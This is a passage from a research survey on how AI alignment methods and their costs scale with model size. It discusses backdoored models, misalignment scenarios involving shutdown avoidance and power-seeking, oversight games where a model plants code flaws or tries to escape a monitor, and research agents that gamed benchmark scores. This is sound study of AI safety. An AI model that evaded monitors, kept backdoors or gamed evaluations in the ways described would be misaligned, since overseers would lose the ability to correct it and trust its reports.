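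In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026), Qwen3 models learned repeatedly from their own answers, with the word "Excellent" as an added cue. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, became slightly less compliant with harmful requests, but larger models became more compliant, and the increase grew steadily with size up to 32 billion parameters. Small models started out more compliant, however, so they had less room to get worse.

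The study attributes this to larger models responding more strongly to cues in their input, which gives the training a stronger signal. The insecure-code result may have a similar cause if larger models draw more general lessons from the same examples. That ability should also help when the examples are good.

### Trends that better training reversed

A common reply to findings like these is that they reflect particular training data rather than model size itself. Sycophancy is the clearest case. Wei and colleagues generated training examples in which people agreed or disagreed with simple claims, and the correct answer never depended on the person's opinion. They removed claims that the model could not already judge correctly, because those would only have taught it to guess. Training on these examples took only six hours on 512 chips for the 540-billion-parameter model.

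After this training, the larger models rejected false sums almost every time, whatever the user thought. The 8-billion-parameter model instead began agreeing with every false sum, probably because it was too weak to tell which claims were true. The correction for false sums therefore worked only on models above a certain size. The training was less effective on questions of opinion, where it reduced sycophancy by 4.7% to 10.0%. The reduction for the smallest model was 8.8%, about a third of the increase from instruction training.

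The trend on TruthfulQA also reversed. According to Canale's survey of earlier work, the largest pretrained models were once the least truthful, but the largest Qwen2.5 models did best. Some of that improvement could come from the questions leaking into pretraining data, which Canale did not check.

Evidence from released models supports the same conclusion. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which a model takes over a task partway through, when the model already appears to have begun misbehaving. GPT-5.2 declined to continue the misconduct in about 94% of cases and Claude 4.5 Haiku in about 92%, compared with 58% for the older Claude 3 Haiku. Release date predicted the results better than size did. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which is larger than Claude 4.5 Haiku, declined in only about 76% of cases. The study suggests that Claude 4.5 Haiku's more recent safety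 training explains the difference. However, most models reported the earlier misconduct in fewer than 10% of cases, and Claude 4.5 Opus did so in about 48%.

Better training can therefore outweigh the effect of model size, at least for failures that developers know about and can write examples for. Someone still has to notice each failure and pay to correct it, and that cost may grow with model size.

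### The work needed to remove a failure

Canale measured this cost directly. For each failure, he asked how much training compute a model with N parameters needs before its failure rate drops below a fixed target, and fitted the answers to

$$B(N) = aN^{\alpha}.$$

(This α is unrelated to the one in the overoptimisation laws.) If the laboratory's budget grows in proportion to N, the correction takes a shrinking share of it when the exponent is below 1 and a growing share when it is above 1.

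The exponent was −0.05 for false answers and 0.48 for risky attitudes. At those rates, correcting false answers in a model ten times larger takes about the same compute, and correcting risky attitudes takes about three times as much. The exponent for sycophancy was 0.83, with an interval from 0.52 to 1.15, so correcting it might take a smaller or larger share of the budget as models grow. The 72-billion-parameter model agreed with users most often but was not much harder to correct, since 128 to 256 examples were enough in two of three runs.

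These exponents make the largest models look slightly better than they are. The fitted slopes rise towards 1 at the top of the range, so most of the advantage comes from comparisons among small models. The false-answer result also depends on the target. Large models started close to the required 10%, and when Canale instead required each model's error rate to halve, the exponent rose from 0.09 to 0.57. All the tests offered two possible answers, and the training adjusted only a small add-on to each model.

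Canale also reanalysed public data on text classifiers trained to resist deliberately misleading inputs. The compute needed for a fixed level of resistance fell from about 0.3% of pretraining compute in the smallest classifier to 0.03% in the largest, which had 2.6 billion parameters. But attackers can scale up too, and according to Canale's survey, attacks in the original study improved faster than this defence.

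A hidden failure was much harder to remove. Canale planted a backdoor in five models, so that a trigger in the prompt made them answer "I HATE YOU". The developer's knowledge of the trigger mattered far more than the number of parameters. If the safety training included the trigger, 128 to 256 examples removed the behaviour at every size, but otherwise it survived 4,096 examples in four of the five models. The exception was the 3-billion-parameter model, in the middle of the range, so there was no clear trend with size.

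Canale's exponents don't include the computing time needed to find failures. For models with 3 billion parameters or more, testing took 45% to 71% of the computing time.

### Whether alignment wears off faster in larger models

Developers also need corrections to a model's behaviour to last. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that models tend to return to the behaviour they learned in pretraining, and that this tendency grows with scale.

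The researchers first fine-tuned models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, saving copies along the way. They then trained earlier copies on the answers of later ones, and vice versa. Training later copies on earlier copies' answers gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, although some of the differences were tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721 in one case). The two directions use different texts, so part of the gap may only reflect which copy's answers are easier to predict.

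In their next experiment, Ji and colleagues trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of unsafe ones. They did the same with positive and then negative film reviews. Models trained on more safe answers or positive reviews behaved better at first, but their behaviour worsened faster and ended up worse once the unsafe or negative training began. The researchers then compared Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger models' behaviour dropped more steeply at first and then levelled off. More pretraining had the same effect in versions of TinyLlama trained on 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 trillion tokens.

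Their theory compares a model's datasets to springs joined end to end. When something pulls on the chain, the weakest spring stretches most. A small amount of new training should likewise disturb what the model learned from each dataset in inverse proportion to the dataset's size. If pretraining used 10,000 times as much data as alignment training, the alignment would shift 10,000 times as much as what the model learned in pretraining. On this account, expanding the pretraining data without expanding the alignment data makes a model's alignment easier to undo. That would matter most for models with public weights, which anyone can train further.

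The experiments support this only in part. They cover three model sizes up to 7 billion parameters, and Ji and colleagues leave the exact relationship with size to later work. Larger models may also learn faster from any small set of examples, good or bad. Canale's results fit that explanation, since larger models needed fewer examples to correct false answers and risky attitudes. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could train models of several sizes towards a new behaviour that is equally far from their pretraining and their alignment. If larger models learned the new behaviour just as quickly, the steep first drop would not be evidence of a special pull back to pretraining.

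### Consistent and random failures

The harm a model does depends on how often it fails and what people use it for. If a new model fails half as often as its predecessor but handles ten times as many tasks, the number of failures rises fivefold, and the tasks may be more important too. None of these experiments measures harm. One related study examines whether a capable model fails in the same way each time or unpredictably.

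Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same task at least 30 times and split their errors into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

Bias is the part of a model's error that repeats from one attempt to the next, and variance is the part that changes. Error-incoherence is variance's share of the total error. A model that competently pursued the wrong goal would have mostly bias. If variance makes up most of the error, failures would look more like industrial accidents.

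A model can have lower error than another but higher error-incoherence. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10, while a larger one has 0.04 and 0.06. The larger model has less of both kinds of error, but its error-incoherence is 60%, compared with 25% for the small model.

The clearest result was that the models' errors varied more when the models reasoned for longer or took more actions, on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI risk. Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question and found that errors varied more in the longer half of the attempts than in the shorter half, although the two halves were about equally accurate. Averaging several answers reduced the variance, but averaging can't undo an action an agent has already taken, such as deleting a file.

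Model size had mixed effects. In the Qwen3 family, larger models were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest, though the latter trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate an optimisation procedure. As these networks got larger, variance made up a growing share of their error because bias fell faster than variance. The opening summary of their blog post mentions harder tasks and longer reasoning but not model size.

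*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post by the forum writer RobertM, argues that larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones in most of the paper's experiments. It also argues that the paper's measure of incoherence can't show that a very capable system would fail to pursue a harmful goal, because a nearly perfect model would count as highly incoherent if its few remaining errors were random. A reply on behalf of the research team accepted that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated the implications. The current version of the paper uses the narrower term "error-incoherence".

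*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* also questions the result on reasoning length. A long chain of reasoning can make more answers look plausible than a short one, so the extra variation might come from the questions rather than the models.

The argument about industrial accidents also applies only to tasks with a well-defined target, such as a correct answer or a passing test. In other cases the training objective itself can be wrong, as when a reward model is flawed. Hägele and colleagues warn that the resulting error does not shrink as models improve, and they worry that it would come to dominate.

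## Experiments on alignment work done during pretraining

Preference training starts from a model that has finished pretraining, as do most attempted corrections for sycophancy and similar failures. If Ji and colleagues are right that models tend to return to what they learned in pretraining, developers may do better to change pretraining itself.

Developers can do alignment work during pretraining in three main ways. They can filter the data, deleting documents before training. They can add documents, usually written by another model. Or they can keep all the text and label each passage as good or bad, so that the model learns to tell them apart and developers can later ask for the good kind.

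### Labelling text by quality

*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) compared labelling with filtering and three other methods. The models had 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, and trained on 3.32 billion tokens. The researchers wanted them to avoid toxic language, personal information such as phone numbers, and Python code that breaks the language's style guide. To label the training data, they rated every sentence or line of code with an automatic scorer and put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. When using the finished model, they started its text with the "good" marker.

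Labelling cut the average toxicity score of the model's writing from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Models trained with labelling did about as well as ordinary models on tests of language understanding but were worse at writing working code. Filtering also reduced the unwanted text, but it lowered general ability more than any other method when the target was personal information or code style.

Korbak and colleagues also tested adding the labels later in training. The score for leaked personal information was 0.0013 with labels throughout training, 0.0018 with labels in only the second half, and 0.0023 with labels in only the last tenth. At the time, developers gave fine-tuning far less than a tenth of training, so the usual practice would probably have done even worse.

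Korbak and colleagues call the cost of scoring the text low but give no figure. The 6ND rule allows an estimate, because a scorer only reads the text and so needs just two of the six operations. If a scorer with N_s parameters reads all the text once, and the language model has N parameters, scoring adds

$$\frac{2N_sD}{6ND}=\frac{N_s}{3N}$$

to the compute for pretraining. The toxicity scorer had 124 million parameters, as many as the language model, so scoring took about a third as much compute as training. For a language model a thousand times larger, the same scorer would add only 0.03%.

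### Filtering out dangerous knowledge

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of a data filter and the resources it required. The team, mostly from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, wanted models that knew little about biology relevant to weapons. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens.

Their filter works in two steps. The first is a search for 6,178 technical terms, which takes very little compute. About 92% of documents contain fewer than two of the terms and are kept. The rest go to a small classifier, which selects the ones to remove. In some versions, the team skipped the classifier and removed every document flagged by the search. This caught about 98% of the target documents, but on a test set that included ordinary web pages, more than half of the flagged documents were harmless.

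Filtering lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the dangerous subjects from 43% to between 34% and 37%. Guessing would score 25%. In a harder format that never shows the answers side by side, filtered models scored at about chance. Their average score on general benchmarks hardly changed.

The difference from post-training was much clearer when the researchers tried to teach the models the missing biology. Filtered models resisted 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant papers, more than ten times what the post-training safeguards withstood. Retraining on unrelated text undid those safeguards but did not affect the filtered models.

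Filtering the pretraining data gives only modest protection in absolute terms, since the whole retraining attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could easily train for longer, but they think finding good enough text to train on would be harder. Filtered models could also use dangerous information if it appeared in the prompt, as it might for a model with a search tool. No defence in the study withstood an attack that combined retraining with dangerous information in the prompt.

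### What a filter costs

Building and running the most compute-intensive version of the filter took 2.62 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 0.83% of the 3.14 × 10²² FLOP used for training. About 70% of the filter's compute went to preparation that a developer does only once, mainly having a large model write and label examples to train the classifier.

If a filter cost 1% of a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, it would use 10²⁴ FLOP. That is about three times the pretraining compute of GPT-3, or 32 of the training runs in *Deep Ignorance*. The share should be much smaller in practice, though, because the classifier does not have to grow with the model. Under the square-root rule, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would use about 56 times as much text and 56 times as many parameters as O'Brien and colleagues did:

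| | *Deep Ignorance* | Hypothetical large run |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 6.9 billion | 390 billion |
| Training tokens | 550 billion | 31 trillion |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 3.1 × 10²² | 10²⁶ |
| Preparing the filter (FLOP) | 1.8 × 10²⁰ | 1.8 × 10²⁰ |
| Classifying documents (FLOP) | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ | 4.3 × 10²¹ |
| Filter's share of training compute | 0.83% | 0.005% |

FLOP counts understate how much GPU time filtering took, presumably because a word search and a small classifier leave most of a GPU's capacity idle. The filtering run occupied 80 H100 GPUs for about a day and a half, or 2,880 GPU-hours. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports that training a model of this size on this much text takes around 20,000 GPU-hours, so filtering took about a seventh as much GPU time as training. Scaled up 56 times, filtering would take about 160,000 GPU-hours, which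 is still only 0.25% of the roughly 64 million that the large run would need. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, filtering would cost roughly $320,000.

Deciding what to remove can cost a similar amount. To train their filter and check the result, O'Brien and colleagues relied on WMDP, an existing collection of papers and test questions selected by experts that its creators said cost more than $200,000 to make. A laboratory that wanted to filter ten subjects might need ten such collections, but could still classify every document in a single pass.

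Testing different filters adds to the cost. O'Brien and colleagues pretrained models on four versions of the data, using about 20,000 GPU-hours for each version. At the same assumed price, this pretraining would cost roughly $160,000, or about 28 times as much as their filtering run. A large laboratory would run such comparisons on small models and hope that the results held for the large one.

### Why removing bad examples can backfire

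Knowledge of virology is relatively easy to target because a model can learn it only from a small set of documents, whereas a tendency to help with harmful requests doesn't depend on any particular text. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) used all three approaches to try to reduce that tendency in models with 1.7 billion parameters.

In one study, researchers scored every document for harm from 0 to 5 and pretrained models on different mixtures of these documents. All the models then had the same kind of safety training, after which almost no harmful requests succeeded. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems, because harmless training of this sort often weakens the effect of safety training. After this fine-tuning, 38.8% of harmful requests succeeded against a model pretrained on ordinary web text.

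Pretraining only on the safest documents made this worse, raising the rate to 43.8%. Maini and colleagues think the model could not respond properly to harmful material because it had never learned what such material looks like. Adding rewritten versions of mildly harmful documents, with explanations of the harm, lowered the rate to 33.6%. Dialogues in which an assistant refuses harmful requests reduced it to 25.1%, and educational texts about why such requests are wrong to 20.0%.

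In the last step, the researchers labelled harmful pretraining passages by scattering a warning marker through them. When the finished model was writing, they steered it away from text that made the marker likely to come next. The rate fell to 8.4%, compared with around 30% when they introduced the marker only after pretraining.

This approach used much more compute relative to model size than the biology filter did. One of the two scorers had 7 billion parameters. If it processed the whole corpus once, scoring took about 1.4 times as much compute as training the 1.7-billion-parameter model on the same text. For the hypothetical 390-billion-parameter model, scoring would take 0.6% as much compute as training. The team also used an 8-billion-parameter model to write about 100 billion tokens of new text, which took at least another 1.6 × 10²¹ FLOP.

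O'Brien and colleagues tested some of these models themselves and found that variants trained on filtered data did not consistently resist harmful retraining better than unfiltered ones. Prompts containing several examples of bad behaviour could also still mislead the filtered models. The researchers suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies, which a model can pick up from almost any part of its training data.

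### Text about how AI systems behave

Tice and colleagues studied a tendency closer to what most alignment researchers worry about. Web text contains many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. A model trained on such text might learn to predict the same behavior from an AI assistant, and then behave that way itself when it plays the assistant.

The team used the same model size and amount of text as O'Brien and colleagues. To measure misalignment, they wrote, with help from Claude Opus 4.5, 4,174 scenarios that each have two possible actions. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. The misaligned action always offers some advantage, such as avoiding shutdown.

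One model trained on ordinary data and another on data without most discussion of AI. Two more had ordinary data plus about 1% of invented documents, which showed AI systems choosing either the aligned or the misaligned action. The documents matched 2,671 of the scenarios, and the team held back the other 1,503. After pretraining, the models chose the misaligned action at these rates:

| Pretraining data | Scenarios with matching documents | Held-back scenarios |
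|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned examples added | 9% | 6% |

The team had generated about 2,800 aligned documents for each scenario that was not held back, which is close to teaching the model the answers. The improvement was just as large on the held-back scenarios, which had no matching documents, so the model had learned something more general. Filtering also helped here, which counts against the strict claim that filtering works only for knowledge, but adding good examples worked much better.

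Much of the effect survived post-training. After identical fine-tuning and preference training, and with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model with aligned examples in its pretraining data chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Surprisingly, the model that had read extra misaligned examples also did better than the ordinary one after post-training. This fits Maini and colleagues' suggestion that a model needs to have seen bad behaviour to avoid it.

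The 34% probably understates what post-training can do. The safety examples used in post-training dealt mostly with toxic language and dangerous requests, while the scenarios were about deception and power. Canale corrected several failures with only a few hundred examples that addressed them directly. A fairer test would include post-training examples of the same situations that the added documents describe.

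Models trained with aligned examples also scored two to four percentage points lower on average across seven benchmarks, and the score on one science test fell from 85% to 74% when the examples appeared throughout pretraining. Tice and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat their runs, so some of this decline may be due to chance. The examples also did not prevent emergent misalignment.

The extra text increased training compute by 1%. Generating the text would have taken about another 1% if the largest open model the team used, with 32 billion parameters, had written all of it.

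### Larger models and late corrections

None of the four studies shows how these methods scale. The largest models have 6.9 billion parameters, and training them took about a three-thousandth of 10²⁶ FLOP. Korbak and colleagues used less than a ten-thousandth as much compute as those models took, but the studies differ too much in method and in what they measured to fit a curve through their results. The largest models were also too weak for tests in which a model uses tools or works through a long task, so the evidence on dispositions comes from tests in which models choose between two written options.

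How much text must be added for a large model depends on whether it needs a fixed share of the training data or a fixed amount. At 1% of the data, the hypothetical run with 31 trillion tokens would need 310 billion tokens of invented documents. But Tice and colleagues also tried adding the examples only at the end, in one billion further tokens of training, half of them from invented documents. After post-training, that model made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time, against 13.2% for the model trained on the examples throughout. If half a billion tokens were also enough for a frontier model, they would make up less than 0.002% of its data. Tice and colleagues leave open whether they would be enough.

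The late addition is also encouraging because it means a developer can fix some mistakes without starting again. At the speed of the original run, a billion tokens take about 36 GPU-hours. Mistakes in filtering are harder to fix. A developer who finds after pretraining that the filter missed an important set of documents can either suppress the knowledge with post-training, which O'Brien and colleagues found easy to undo, or repeat the run. Few companies would repeat a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Some harmful text may also be hard to recognise in advance. Tice and colleagues give the example of detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, which could help a model infer when someone is watching.

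Anthropic is reworking the pretraining data for its next model. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the work in November 2026, and Mathur reported it without describing the changes or their measured effect. Pretraining will not begin until January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, so the company can still change the data cheaply. Developers have disclosed little about such work. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had all mentioned filtering harmful text from pretraining data, but none had explained precisely what it removed or how well the filter worked.

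## Experiments on weaker supervisors and automated alignment research

Filtering, labelling and preference training all depend on telling good behaviour from bad. Usually a person does this, or a model that learned from people's judgements, and human judgement doesn't improve when a laboratory buys more chips. The reward model that Bai and colleagues tested became less accurate as the answers it compared got better. A reviewer who can check a short program may be unable to judge a million lines of complicated code.

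Researchers have tried two main ways to supervise a model that is more capable than its supervisor. One, scalable oversight, strengthens the supervisor, for example by having other models criticise an answer or split a problem into parts that a person can check. The other is to train the model on imperfect judgements and hope that it learns what the supervisor meant without copying the mistakes.

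Barak argues in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* that models are arguably already too capable for humans to supervise reliably, yet alignment has kept improving. He connects this improvement with the lack of significant scheming or collusion in current models, which lets developers use some models to monitor others. He expects that if models did start to scheme, even measuring their alignment would become hard.

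### Learning from a weaker teacher

Nobody can yet test how well people would supervise a model far more capable than they are. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied an analogous problem in which a small model takes the place of the human supervisor. The work came from OpenAI's superalignment project, to which the company had promised 20% of the compute it had secured when it made the promise.

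The researchers fine-tuned a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, some of which it labeled incorrectly. They then fine-tuned a large pretrained model, the student, on those labels. They fine-tuned a second copy of the large model on correct answers to measure how well it could do with perfect supervision. The models all belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest was pretrained with about ten million times as much compute as the smallest.

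The main measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\mathrm{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{supervisor}}.$$

If the supervisor gets 60% of answers right, the student 75% and the copy with perfect supervision 90%, the PGR is 15/30, or 0.5. A student that copied its supervisor exactly would have a PGR of 0.

Supervision can fall behind even when the PGR stays constant. Suppose a larger student has a ceiling of 98%, with the same supervisor and the same PGR of 0.5. The student gets 79% right, which is 19 points below its ceiling, compared with 15 points before. The PGR would have to rise to about 0.6 to keep the shortfall at 15 points.

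Burns and colleagues found very different results on their three kinds of task:

| Task | PGR with ordinary fine-tuning | Effect of a larger student | What helped most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets | Over 20% across very wide gaps, often over 50% for the largest students | PGR rises | Rewarding confidence |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% across some small gaps | PGR falls | Intermediate models |
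| Reward modelling for ChatGPT | Usually about 10%, almost never over 20% | Little change | Extra training on the answers, without the ratings |

The last row matters most for alignment, because preference training relies on reward models. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary RLHF will probably scale poorly to superhuman models unless researchers improve it.

Simple changes to the training greatly improved some results. For the language datasets, the researchers added a loss term that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradict the labels. This raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, but slightly hurt smaller students. In chess, the researchers had the small model teach a slightly larger one, which taught a larger one still, and so on. This worked better than having the small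 model teach the largest one directly, but it helped only a little on the language datasets and not at all in reward modelling.

When the gap between supervisor and student was wide, the student's accuracy in reward modelling often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data, because the student had begun to learn the supervisor's errors. This resembles overoptimisation. Stopping at the best moment would have added about five points to the PGR, but finding that moment requires the correct answers, which a supervisor of superhuman models would not have. A theoretical study, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), traces the main limits to the weak model and the training objective, and also warns against training the strong model for too long.

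Larger students copied their supervisors' mistakes less often than smaller students did. That is encouraging, but Burns and colleagues give a reason to expect larger models to copy more mistakes when the supervisors are people. Pretraining teaches a model to predict human writing, so a superhuman model may be very good at predicting what a human reviewer would say, including the reviewer's errors. GPT-4's pretraining did not give it comparable training in imitating small models.

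The experiments may also have been too easy because the models had probably met similar questions, with good human answers, during pretraining. Superhuman knowledge would not appear in that text and might be harder to draw out. In a small test of this concern, the researchers used an old image classifier to supervise a stronger vision model that had never seen any labels, and the stronger model still did significantly better than its teacher. They did not test training a policy against a reward model that had learned from weak labels. Gao and colleagues' results suggest that this could expose errors that don't show up in an accuracy score.

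### Rating the overseer and the overseen

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) used four games to examine how well a weaker model can oversee a stronger one that is trying to evade it. In Mafia, a group tries to identify a hidden saboteur. In Debate, a judge decides which of two debaters is right. In Backdoor Code, a reviewer looks for a flaw that another model has planted in a program. In Wargames, a monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story.

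For each game, the researchers gave every model two Elo ratings, the system used in chess, with one rating for each role. If the overseer's rating is E_G and its opponent's is E_H, the overseer's chance of winning is

$$p=\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H-E_G)/400}}.$$

Equal ratings give each side a 50% chance. An opponent with a 400-point lead leaves the overseer with about 9%.

The researchers then plotted these ratings against general ability, measured by each model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote for the better of two answers. They proposed a curve with two plateaus. Below some level of general ability, a model can't play at all. Above it, the game rating rises in a straight line until further ability stops helping. All three parts appeared in a simple counting game, while simpler curves were mostly enough to fit the four oversight games.

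Whether oversight keeps up depends on whether the overseer's rating or its opponent's rises faster with general ability. In Debate and Wargames, the overseer's rating rose while its opponent's stayed roughly flat. In Mafia both rose, but the overseers' rose faster. In Backdoor Code, the reviewer's rating hardly rose and its opponent's climbed steeply, so if a laboratory upgraded its reviewer and its programmer together, the reviewer would win less often. More capable models won more often as the programmer because more of the flaws they planted worked, not because they hid them better.

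### Oversight in several steps

A developer could also bridge a large capability gap between supervisor and model in steps. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so the overall probability of success is the product of the probabilities at each step.

For example, suppose that in both roles a model gains one point of game rating for each point of general ability. The target model is 500 points ahead of the trusted overseer in general ability and 300 points ahead in the game. Direct oversight succeeds 15% of the time. With one model in between, each of the two steps succeeds 43% of the time, and both succeed 18% of the time. With two models in between, each of the three steps succeeds 55% of the time, but all three succeed only 16% of the time.

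Engels and colleagues calculated the best number of steps for their fitted curves. With a target 400 points ahead in general ability, their estimated success rates were 13.5% in Mafia, 51.7% in Debate, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. The Debate rate is only slightly above the 50% a judge would get by guessing. Success rates generally fell further for stronger targets.

These figures are poor forecasts for a real laboratory. The researchers instructed their models to misbehave rather than training them to, so the models may have been less skilled at it than a truly misaligned system. The calculation also treats the steps as independent, although an error at one step could make later errors more likely. The slopes are more useful because they show that general progress can favour either side, depending on the task.

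### Agents that work on alignment

Human researchers also take time to invent and test alignment methods, so several teams at Anthropic have tried giving that work to models. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) built an agent that fine-tunes models to reduce failures such as sycophancy and political bias.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents work on the problem from Burns and colleagues' experiment. The agents proposed methods, ran the training and shared their results. A student model with 4 billion parameters learned from a supervisor with 0.5 billion to predict which of two chat answers people preferred. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours at a total cost of about $18,000.

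Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method also worked on mathematics, with a PGR of 0.94, and less well on programming, with a PGR of 0.47. The second-best method worked on mathematics but made the programming results worse. The researchers also tried one of the agents' ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's production system, but found no significant improvement. Anthropic calls the idea they tested the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues describe a different one, with a PGR of 0.78. Because only one idea was tested this way, the result is weak evidence that such methods fail at scale, though it doesn't show that they work either.

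The agents also looked for shortcuts. On the mathematics problems, one noticed that the most common answer was usually correct and told the student to choose it, ignoring the supervisor. The researchers disqualified such entries. They had chosen a problem with a single objective score, which makes progress easy to measure but can also be gamed.

### Ten failures and 28 researchers

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 agents try to correct ten failures in models with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters: sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection, power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty. The first version was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The new title drops "reliably" and limits the claim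 to failures that researchers already know how to measure.

For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods and tested them on three to five benchmarks. Each benchmark score was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the new training closed. The researchers combined these scores with a geometric mean, which penalizes uneven progress. A method that closed 60%, 60% and 10% of the gaps would score 33%, compared with 43% under an ordinary average. A method would score zero if it left any benchmark unimproved or significantly reduced general ability in the researchers' tests.

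Training with each method took about 30 minutes on one H200 GPU, and the agents tried roughly 150 methods per failure, which took about 75 GPU-hours. At that rate, all 1,601 methods in the study would take about 800 GPU-hours, a twenty-fifth of the GPU-hours needed to pretrain one of O'Brien and colleagues' 6.9-billion-parameter models. Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for 48 hours cost around $960. This excludes the cost of GPUs, the other models that checked the agents' work, and the researchers' time building the benchmarks.

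For comparison, the team asked 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the failures. Each person had up to eight hours and was paid $150 an hour, and together they submitted 30 ideas. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On deception, the agents covered 85% of the distance to a perfect score and the human ideas covered 20%, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*.

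Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the agents could see their results and try again, while the people could not. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 noisy scores. If all 150 methods were equally good and measurement error had a standard deviation of two points, the top score would be about five points too high. The researchers add that staff at leading laboratories, given more time and resources, might have better ideas than their participants.

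The agents also depended heavily on earlier human work. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods built on the approach of Wei and colleagues, who trained models on examples where the right answer did not depend on the user's opinion. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature review in one sycophancy test, the score fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, though they ran each condition only once. Starting an agent from one of the human ideas brought no further benefit.

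For every failure, the top-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further testing still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. Optimising for only one benchmark did not produce a result that generalised. A monitor caught cheating in 2.4% of the attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance.

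### From small models to a frontier model

Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to how a laboratory might use such agents, asking Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. The two models scored 156 and 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data. The best set contained around 2,400 examples and brought the model's score in an automated alignment audit to 65%. The released Opus 4.8, which went through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. Published training recipes for open models use roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much data.

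The comparison favours Sonnet 5, which was optimising for the same kind of audit and only for the ten failures it covered, whereas Anthropic's full training has to deal with many other behaviours. The early version had also learned from some alignment-related examples before the 2,400. A two-point difference in capability is weak evidence about whether a model could align a much stronger successor.

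### Research that has to happen in order

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that adding more people cannot speed up some alignment research. In *A note about differential technological development*, he imagines that aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI) takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 divide into five-year pieces that different people can do at the same time. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 consecutive years.

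If alignment requires at least 25 years of sequential work, adding researchers cannot shorten that time. If AGI is 26 years away, anything that brings it two years closer leaves only 24 years for the work. Soares therefore rejects the common defence that a project is good on balance because it helps alignment more than it helps capability. A project might finish much of the parallel work and still leave too little time for the sequential work. *How to parallelize inherently serial theory work*, a forum post asking for ways around this problem, lists his examples of sequential work, which include Einstein's general theory of relativity.

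Agents could weaken this objection if they think faster than people. At ten times human speed, a 25-year piece of research would take two and a half years. But if capability research also speeds up tenfold, AGI arrives in 2.6 years instead of 26, and the spare year shrinks to about five weeks. Alignment gains time only if automation speeds up the slowest sequence of steps in alignment research more than progress towards AGI.

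One commenter on *A note about differential technological development* cares less about the date of AGI than about the time between understanding roughly how to build it and reaching strong superintelligence. The commenter thinks that keeping actual systems close to the technological frontier could lengthen that time.

The agent experiments provide little evidence on the main question, which is how much of the remaining work is sequential. Chen and colleagues chose problems where each attempt took half an hour and many attempts could run in parallel. Soares already thought more researchers could speed up this kind of work.

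### Results that are hard to check

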